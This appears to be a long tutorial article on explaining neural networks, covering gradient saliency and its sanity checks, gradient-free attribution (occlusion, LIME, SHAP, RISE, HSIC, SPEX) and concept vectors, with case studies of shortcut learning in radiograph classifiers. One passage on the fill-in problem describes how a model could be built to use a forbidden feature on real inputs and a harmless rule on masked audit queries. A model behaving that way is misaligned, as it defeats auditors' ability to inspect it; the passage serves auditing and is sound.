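# Gradient-free and concept-based explanations of neural networks, and their use in validating a model's behaviour

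## Why gradient heatmaps do not validate a network

Explanation methods relate a neural network's output to something a person can inspect. They are needed because nobody writes down the rules a network follows; training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match a set of labelled examples, and the finished weights mean little to a reader. For networks that classify images, the most familiar explanation is a heatmap, which uses colour to mark the pixels that matter most to the output. These pixels are usually identified with a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. Gradient-free attribution instead alters the input, or the values inside the network, and records how the output responds. Concept-based explanation tests whether the network uses a property that a person can name, such as stripes or a hospital tag. Developers use all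 three kinds of method to validate a network, that is, to check that it gives right answers for reasons that will still hold on new data. Gradient heatmaps are a common starting point for this check, but they cannot complete it.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest radiographs from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Such a network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The last layer produces a score for pneumonia. Developers normally judge a network by its held-out accuracy, which is how well it does on images from the same collection that they kept out of training. Zech and colleagues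 measured this with the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images but fell to 0.815 on radiographs from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

Of the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label on 34.2% of its radiographs and the NIH on 1.2%. Ranking images by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image.

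The heatmaps do not establish that the pneumonia network used the token, since they came from the other network. The token was also not necessary for identifying the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, about 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough, on average, to identify it with 95% certainty. Retraining gives better evidence of what the pneumonia network relied on. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but the second gap is far too large to be chance.

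The hospital's signature, whether a token or something subtler in the image, is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the shortcut because the held-out images come from the same hospitals and have the same correlation.

Testing a network at another hospital catches many shortcuts, but it misses those that also work there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built COVID-19 classifiers like those in several publications that year and found that they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Heatmaps frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the labels that tell left from right on a radiograph. To test whether the classifiers used these markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive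 and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed with the marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is a behavioural test, which uses only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. The classifiers also relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both data collections, so this shortcut can still contribute to a good score at a new hospital.

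### Gradient saliency and its limits

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let S(x) be the network's score for one class. Gradient saliency is the derivative

E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x,

which gives one number per pixel: the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. It is a form of attribution, the general name for a score for each part of an input that states how much the part contributed to the output. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the gradient is simply (w₁, w₂), and it describes the model's response to any change, large or small. Deep networks are not linear, and their raw gradients make grainy pictures, so researchers have modified the recipe:

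- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real one, and multiplies by the difference: (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα.
- Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, and uses them to weight those activations into a coarse map.

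A derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. The function f(x) = min(1, 2x) rises until x = 0.5 and is flat from there on. At x = 1 the derivative is 0, so gradient saliency gives x no importance, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag could behave the same way, with its diagnosis unchanged when the tag is made slightly fainter but changed when the tag is removed. SmoothGrad does not help at x = 1 unless the noise is large enough to push x below 0.5.

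Integrated Gradients was a response to this problem. It correctly returns 1 with a baseline of 0, and 0 with a baseline of 0.5, since the output is the same at 0.5 and at 1. The result is relative to the baseline, which the user has to choose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on a choice of this kind, and that studies should report it along with the heatmap.

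Another weakness, whichever baseline is used, is that a heatmap highlights a region without showing what about it matters. The maps of DeGrave and colleagues often highlighted the shoulder region, where a viewer could suspect bone density, a nearby marker, or the edge of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues had grounds to identify the cue as patient positioning only after they moved the clavicles to the top border of the image and saw the predicted odds of COVID-19 rise. Without such an experiment, the interpretation stays open. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* presents gradient maps that highlight the lungs together with heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, and concludes that these are "possibly" signs of a shortcut.

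### The weight-randomisation test

Some heatmaps have a more basic defect in that they hardly depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network for photographs. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. They recomputed the heatmap at each step and compared it with the original. A map that reflects the learned weights should change a great deal. In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% accuracy on the training data, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

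Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it propagates them backwards, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Their maps barely changed however much of the network was randomised. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After several steps of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

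Adebayo and colleagues traced the heatmaps that survive randomising a network's weights to the image itself. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input remains visible in the heatmap even if the gradient is noise. In a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active, and this pattern changes at edges, so even random filters produce an outline of the object. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps, so visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether a heatmap explains the network.

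Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the test's results depend on the task, which limits what the test can show. They designed tasks in which an image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test on these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two deeper objections. First, a common similarity score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), depends on how two maps vary together, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent result because it is different for each network. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they benefit too. Second, the randomisation begins at the output and leaves the lower layers intact until late, and strong activations in those layers tend to dominate the random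 layers above. They prove that if two groups contain the same number of activations but one group is ten times as strong, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised.

Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by blurring the regions each one ranked highest and measuring how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test in 2018, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They concluded that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their blurring test is also flawed, because it produces images unlike any the network trained on.

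In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two new versions. One averages out the noise before comparing maps. The other replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random. None of the ten methods they tested was best across tasks, and none reached the disorder that a fully random network should produce.

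Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026, but more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the critique by Binder and colleagues, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. Choosing a similarity measure is still difficult, including for gradient-free methods. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from RISE, a gradient-free method, look nearly identical before and after randomisation by cosine similarity, although their ranking of image regions deteriorates. After randomisation, a map built into that paper's own network had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between their top tenths of regions was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map therefore fails the test by cosine similarity but passes by overlap. Failing the test is a reason to suspect a map, but passing is only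 weak evidence in its favour.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

These disputes involve two properties that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see. The edge detector's pictures are plausible, but they can't be faithful because they are produced without a model.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tiled four images into a grid and gave each tile its own classification head, with no connection to the other three tiles. Any importance that an attribution method assigns to a disconnected tile is therefore certainly an error. In one example, Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation test, highlights a butterfly in a disconnected tile. Someone looking for the evidence behind the label "butterfly"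 would probably find that map convincing.

An implausible map, the opposite case, is harder to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared heatmaps from five methods with regions that experts had marked. For collapsed lungs, their 11 networks reached AUCs between 0.77 and 0.87, but the share of top-ranked pixels that fell inside the expert's region was between 0.009 and 0.033. Those regions cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ranking would score about 0.014. The networks may rely on something else in the picture, such as the chest tubes that Zech and colleagues had warned about, which treat a collapsed lung and so appear on many of the positive radiographs. Or the maps may be unfaithful, or the marked regions may be so small that a near miss counts as a complete miss. Overlap with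 an expert's drawing measures plausibility, so it cannot show which explanation is right. If the networks do rely on something else, an implausible map is more useful than a plausible one because it exposes the shortcut.

Picking a method with a good reputation does not solve the problem. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 attribution methods on six measures in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50, a standard network, was 2.67 for everyday photographs and 7.78 for CT scans.

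### The validation loop

A heatmap is most useful as a source of suspicions, and experiments that plant a known shortcut in the training data measure how good a source it is. Acting on a suspicion takes further work, which forms a cycle, the validation loop:

1. Suspect a fault, for example that the network uses a hospital tag.
2. Test for it, by changing the suspected feature and recording the output.
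3. Repair the model or its training data.
4. Test again, for the old fault and for any new one that the repair has introduced.

In practice, teams divide the loop into more stages. DeGrave and colleagues completed the first two steps for the laterality markers, forming a suspicion from the heatmap and then getting evidence for it from the swap.

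## How gradient-free attribution works

Gradient-free attribution runs experiments on the network instead of computing a derivative, usually by hiding part of an input and running the network on the rest. Each run is called a forward pass, or query. Most of these methods are black-box, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs, but a few read activations inside the network.

To use any gradient-free attribution method, the user divides the input into d parts, such as patches or words, and chooses a fill-in to replace each hidden part. The user also chooses which combinations of parts to hide and which formula turns the model's outputs into one score per part. A mask m records a combination as a list of d ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a part and 0 hides it. Below, f(m) is the model's output on the masked input.

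### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and monitored the classifier's output, to find out whether the network had located the object or was using its surroundings. A region's score is the fall in the output when the square covers it:

aᵢ = f(everything visible) − f(everything except part i visible).

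Occlusion fails when two regions carry the same evidence. Suppose a radiograph has two hospital markers, either of which is enough for the model's maximum output of 1. The output is then f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x is 1 for a visible marker and 0 for a hidden one. With both visible, x₁ + x₂ = 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 for both markers. Hiding either marker alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also gives each a score of 0, even though hiding both lowers the output to 0.

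Real networks have this kind of redundancy. The hospital classifier of Zech and colleagues could rely on any of many image regions, so covering one with a grey square would hardly have changed its prediction.

Hiding several parts at once avoids this problem, but d parts have 2ᵈ possible masks, which is about 563 trillion for a 7 × 7 grid of patches. The methods below differ mainly in which masks they sample and how they combine the model's outputs.

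### LIME: a linear fit around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates the model near one input with a linear formula:

1. Divide an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, or a text into words.
2. Draw random masks, grey out the hidden superpixels or drop the hidden words, and run the model on each masked copy.
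3. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d to the outputs by weighted least squares, keeping only a handful of parts so that a person can read the result.

The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of part i. For the two markers there are four possible masks. If all four have equal weight, the fit is 0.25 + 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂, so each marker's attribution is 0.5. If σ is so small that the copy with both markers hidden has almost no weight, the other three outputs are all 1 and the coefficients shrink towards 0. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user sets by rule of thumb. It also varies with random sampling, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting the explanation.

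LIME can still be useful for finding shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME gave large coefficients to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also note that no set of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

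### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's rules of thumb with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start with everything hidden, reveal the parts one at a time in some order, and credit each part with the change in output when it appears. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Written over sets S of parts that are already visible, it is

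φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i.

With two markers there are two orders. If marker 1 appears first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and marker 2 adds nothing. In the other order, marker 2 gets all the credit. Averaging gives each marker one half. (Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline with both markers hidden, gives the same answer here.)

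Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with everything hidden.
- Missingness: a part that was already absent gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

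This uniqueness holds only once the user has fixed what "hidden" means, and different fill-ins give different Shapley values.

An exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ masks. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks with the same kind of linear fit as LIME, but it weights each mask by

π(m) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where k is the number of visible parts and C(d, k) is the number of masks with k visible parts. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both. Among the rest, it is largest for masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything, since these come closest to isolating a single part. Regression also makes better use of a limited number of queries than averaging over randomly drawn orders. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016)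 found its estimates much more accurate.

### RISE and D-RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) dispenses with the linear fit. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all masks that leave it visible. With N random masks M₁ to M_N, the estimate for pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σᵢ f(image × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ),

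where E[M] is the average mask value, one half in their experiments. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones. RISE enlarges the grid to the size of the image, blending neighbouring values so that hidden areas have soft edges, and then shifts it by a random number of pixels. Hiding individual pixels at random would need far more samples, and small scattered changes can affect a network's output disproportionately.

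In the resulting map, a region that the model ignores scores the average output over all masks, not zero. If the radiograph with two markers also has a third region that the model ignores, RISE gives each marker a score of 1 and the third region 0.75. Only the differences between scores within a map are informative, but they can be quite useful. For example, when ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

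Object detectors need an extra step because they have no single output to average. A detector proposes many boxes, each with a location, a set of class probabilities and, in some designs, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything at all. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to this case under the name D-RISE. For a target box t and a proposed box j, they compute

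s(t, j) = overlap of the boxes × cosine similarity of the class probabilities × objectness of j.

The product is high only if all three factors are high. For each masked image, D-RISE takes the score of the best-matching proposal and uses it in place of RISE's class score. The maps showed that a detector relied on context, finding skis partly from the ski poles and a sink partly from a tap outside its box. The target box doesn't have to come from the detector, so a developer can also investigate an object that the detector missed, for which a gradient method has no output to start from.

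### Sobol and HSIC: more information per query

Sobol and HSIC attribution also use random masks, but they measure how strongly the output depends on whether a patch is visible. Fel, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, used Sobol indices, a tool that engineers apply to models of physical systems. The first-order index of part i is the share of the output's variance that the part explains alone:

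Sᵢ = Var( E[f | mᵢ] ) / Var(f).

The total index also includes the variance from every interaction that involves the part. If each of the two markers is hidden half the time, the output's variance is 3/16. Each marker alone explains a third of this, and their interaction explains the remaining third. Each marker's total index is therefore 2/3, so the method detects both markers, which occlusion missed.

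Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced variance with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can pick up any kind of statistical dependence. The method draws p masks and compares them in pairs. A table K records whether two masks treat patch i alike, and a table L records how similar the two outputs are. If masks that agree on the patch also tend to have similar outputs, the patch matters. The estimate is

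HSICᵢ = trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²,

where multiplying by H subtracts the averages, and the trace adds up the diagonal of the resulting table.

HSIC needs fewer queries because it reuses the same p masks for every patch. To reach an error of the same order, Sobol indices need p × (d + 2) queries, which is 51 times as many on a 7 × 7 grid. The measured difference in running time was smaller. On ResNet-50, Novello and colleagues timed HSIC at 1.0 second with 764 masks and 1.7 seconds with 1,536, compared with 5.3 for Sobol, 4.1 for KernelSHAP, 6.5 for LIME and 8.4 for RISE. Integrated Gradients took 1.0 second, so HSIC with 764 masks was about as fast as at least one gradient method.

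With a suitable way of comparing masks, HSIC can also locate interactions between patches. The interaction score is the joint score of two patches minus their separate scores. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues picked this image as an illustration, and many images have no strong interactions.

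### Methods that need no gradients but read activations

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of activation maps but obtains the weights from forward passes instead of gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. The class score for the masked image determines the map's weight.

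Ablation-CAM leaves the image alone and alters the network. It sets one activation map k to zero, reruns the rest of the network, and uses the relative fall in the class score as the weight:

w_k = (y − y_k) / y,

where y is the original score and y_k the score without map k. The choice between gradients and forward passes is not exclusive, and *FD-CAM* (2022) combines weights of both kinds.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are gradient-free because they compute no derivatives, but they are not black-box methods. Both need the model's activations, so neither works on a model that its owner offers only through an interface. Petsiuk and colleagues point out, however, that some authors call a method "black-box" because it works on any differentiable network, even though it uses the network's weights and gradients.

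### SPEX and ProxySPEX: interactions among many words

A single score per part works poorly for language, because a word's effect often depends on another word. A sentiment classifier rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, and hiding "never" turns the rating negative. Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which obscures the double negative. Scoring every combination of words is possible only for inputs of up to about 20 words, since a 100-word input has about 75 million combinations of five words alone.

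SPEX (spectral explainer) finds the important combinations without trying them all. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the model's output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set of words T:

f(m) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of words in T that m keeps) × F(T).

In the two-marker example, the coefficients for each marker and for the pair are all −1/4, so the interaction is as large as each separate effect. For language models, nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, and SPEX relies on this. It chooses masks in structured groups, which sums the coefficients into a few hundred bins. When a bin contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks in a planned pattern flips its sign in a sequence that identifies the words in T. The pattern comes from an error-correcting code, so the noise from small coefficients in the same bin has little effect.

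This scales to about 1,000 features. It takes roughly 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n model calls for n features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for 100 features. Because the number of calls grows with log n, 1,000 features need only about one and a half times as many.

That still takes a lot of computation for a large model, and ProxySPEX cuts the number of calls about tenfold. It relies on a pattern in how language models combine words: when a set of words matters, the smaller sets inside it usually matter too. When one word was removed from an important set, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of them to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough. Butler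 and colleagues tested it on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls for a review of n words, or 4,096 to 16,384 calls for 256 words. It predicted the model's outputs on new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit did. It does worse when an interaction matters but its smaller parts do not.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever". SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting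 to the wording of the familiar puzzle. A developer could test this by rewording the story.

### What the methods offer beyond gradients

The GPT-4o mini case needed only the probability of an answer, not the model's weights. Black-box methods work equally well on a tree ensemble, which has no useful gradient, or on a model that runs on its vendor's servers. They also measure finite changes, so occlusion can detect the effect of removing a hospital tag even where the gradient is zero.

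The most important advantage of gradient-free methods for validation is that every query is a small behavioural test. When LIME assigns a large coefficient to "Posting", a developer can delete that word from every message and measure how many predictions change. DeGrave and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment when they swapped markers, using a realistic replacement instead of a grey patch.

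Recent work searches directly for the few regions that decide an answer. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, introduced TRACE, which samples masks with a fixed number of regions, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and draws the next round from similar masks. They tested it on two models that answer questions about images, using cases where a model reported an object that was not there. Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94% of the cases for one model and 96% for the other. The results of such a search call for some caution, because it selects masks for their effect on the output and may settle on one that works only because the masked picture is strange.

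### The number of queries

Most of the methods above take more computation than a plain gradient, because they need hundreds or thousands of forward passes instead of one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | Forward passes for one explanation | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 | 64-pixel window moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image, as in Petsiuk and colleagues |
| LIME | 1,000 | Image classifiers, same study |
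| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | VGG16 or ResNet-50, same study |
| KernelSHAP | 5,000 | Object detector, Novello and colleagues |
| Sobol | p × (d + 2) | p sets the precision, d is the number of patches |
| HSIC | 764 or 1,536 | 7 × 7 patches, Novello and colleagues |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | One set of queries covers every object in the image, Petsiuk and colleagues |
| Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | One per activation map | 2,048 for the last layer of ResNet-50 |
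| SPEX | About 20,000 | 100 features, Butler and colleagues |
| ProxySPEX | About a tenth of SPEX | Same accuracy as SPEX, Butler and colleagues |

D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds with the slower Faster R-CNN. That is fast enough for studying a few failures but too slow for monitoring every prediction of a deployed model.

Users can often manage with fewer queries. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on three image classifiers, using a faithfulness score based on gradually hiding the most and least important pixels. With random masks and the RISE formula, the average score was 16.0% for 50 masks, 22.9% for 400 and 25.6% for the full 4,000 or 8,000. LIME's linear fit scored only 6.8% with 50 masks but overtook RISE at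 400.

The same comparison undermines many rankings of these methods. With enough random masks, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and RISE differed by less than two percentage points. How the masks were drawn mattered more. SHAP's formula scored 24.0% with random masks but 18.8% with a scheme close to KernelSHAP's default, which starts from the nearly full and nearly empty masks. When a study reports that RISE beats SHAP, the difference may come from the sampling or the segmentation rather than the formulas.

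### The fill-in problem

A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing part of an image means replacing it, and the attribution depends on the replacement. Covering an already black part of a radiograph with a black square changes nothing, even if the model relies on that part being dark. The replacement can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may identify an oval region of a photograph as a balloon when it appears on a plain background.

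Patch size causes similar problems. If the patches are much smaller than the object, the model can still recognise the object when one is covered, so every score is low. If they are large, a single patch may contain both a hospital tag and the shoulder next to it, and the two share a score. Superpixels help because they follow the outlines in the image. In the comparison by Pihlgren and Främling, they did better than a square grid for every formula.

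A deeper difficulty is that masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Training on whole photographs doesn't determine what a classifier should output for one that is half grey, so its response to such an image may have little to do with its response to real ones. *DECAF* (You, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. The method takes two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, gradually reveals both from an uninformative starting point, and records the difference between the model's two outputs along the way. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the difference in output between the complete images barely changed. Most of the increase came from pairs whose complete images produced almost the same output.

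A masked input is often easy to distinguish from a real one, so a developer who wants to hide a model's behaviour could build a model that uses a forbidden feature on real inputs and switches to a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP would then describe the harmless rule, since nearly all their queries are artificial. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, therefore endorse both methods only for models trained without malicious intent. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should not rely on masked queries alone.

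Most of the proposed remedies make the masked input more realistic. An early variant of occlusion, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) attributes to Zhou and colleagues, uses random pixel values instead of the grey square. Other methods blur the region or use an inpainting model to fill it with a plausible background. Smooth-edged masks, as in RISE, avoid sharp outlines that a network could mistake for objects. Pihlgren and Främling adapted these masks to superpixels by blurring the mask's edges. They found that smooth masks also allow pixels to be scored individually, and that doing so improved the average result for every formula they tried.

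Realistic replacements also have drawbacks. A good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring may remove too little. For Shapley values, Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to fill in an absent feature: with a fixed reference value, with values drawn from the data regardless of the visible features, or with values that are likely given the visible features. This last, conditional version keeps the inputs realistic but is hard to estimate. It can also give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's output is simply x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, where both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so each gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/4, although the model never uses x₂. Drawing x₂ independently of x₁ gives it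 the correct score of 0, but creates inputs that never occur in the data.

The choice of fill-in matters for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the label and often also with signs of disease. A conditional explanation could flag a hospital tag that the model ignores, while a cruder fill-in could produce a response that occurs only on damaged images. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several fill-ins and patch sizes and follow up only the regions whose scores stay high.

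Another way to check the scores is to compare them with the effect of a change that leaves the image realistic. In one experiment, networks were trained to recognise the shape of an object in scenes where the colour of the wall predicted the label. That correlation was then reversed and the loss of accuracy measured. Across 52 saved stages of training, networks tended to lose more accuracy when DECAF's scores favoured the wall over the shape more strongly (correlation 0.936). In a separate test on photographs, DECAF needed 18 forward passes per image, against 256 for RISE, but it requires a version of the image in which only the suspected feature has changed.

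## How concept-based explanation works

LIME's superpixels cannot capture a property such as sepia tone, which does not belong to any one part of an image. Concept-based explanation can handle such properties because it represents a concept as a pattern in the network's activations rather than as a region of the image. The concept can come from examples that a user supplies or from an algorithm that searches the activations for recurring patterns. Alternatively, a developer can build a network that must predict named concepts before it predicts the label.

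### Supplied concepts: CAVs and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user would take these steps:

1. Collect a probe dataset of striped pictures and random pictures.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations of one layer.
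3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
4. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
5. For each zebra picture, compute how the zebra score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV.
6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises. This is the TCAV score.

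Let a be the activations of picture x at the chosen layer, h(a) the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the CAV. The change in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the class score changes with each activation, and its dot product with v combines these rates into one number for the concept.

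Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the class has five pictures:

| Class gradient | Product with the CAV | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | −0.2 | No |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | Yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | No |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | Yes |

Three of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The score depends only on the signs of the products, so 0.8 and 0.1 count the same. If the fourth product were −5 instead of −0.5, the average product would fall from 0.12 to −0.78, but the TCAV score would still be 0.6. Kim and colleagues note that a user could choose a measure that includes the sizes.

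The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels, and the examples don't have to come from its training data. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. The choice of layer does matter, because linear classifiers separated colours well at every layer but separated objects and people better in the later ones. The separation is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80–95%.

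Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A direction unrelated to the class should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. A single random CAV can still score far from 0.5, because when the gradients for all the zebra pictures point roughly the same way, a random direction will raise the class score for nearly all of them or nearly none. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected it.

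A concept can pass the test without having a large influence. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. This is highly significant, even though the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the pictures.

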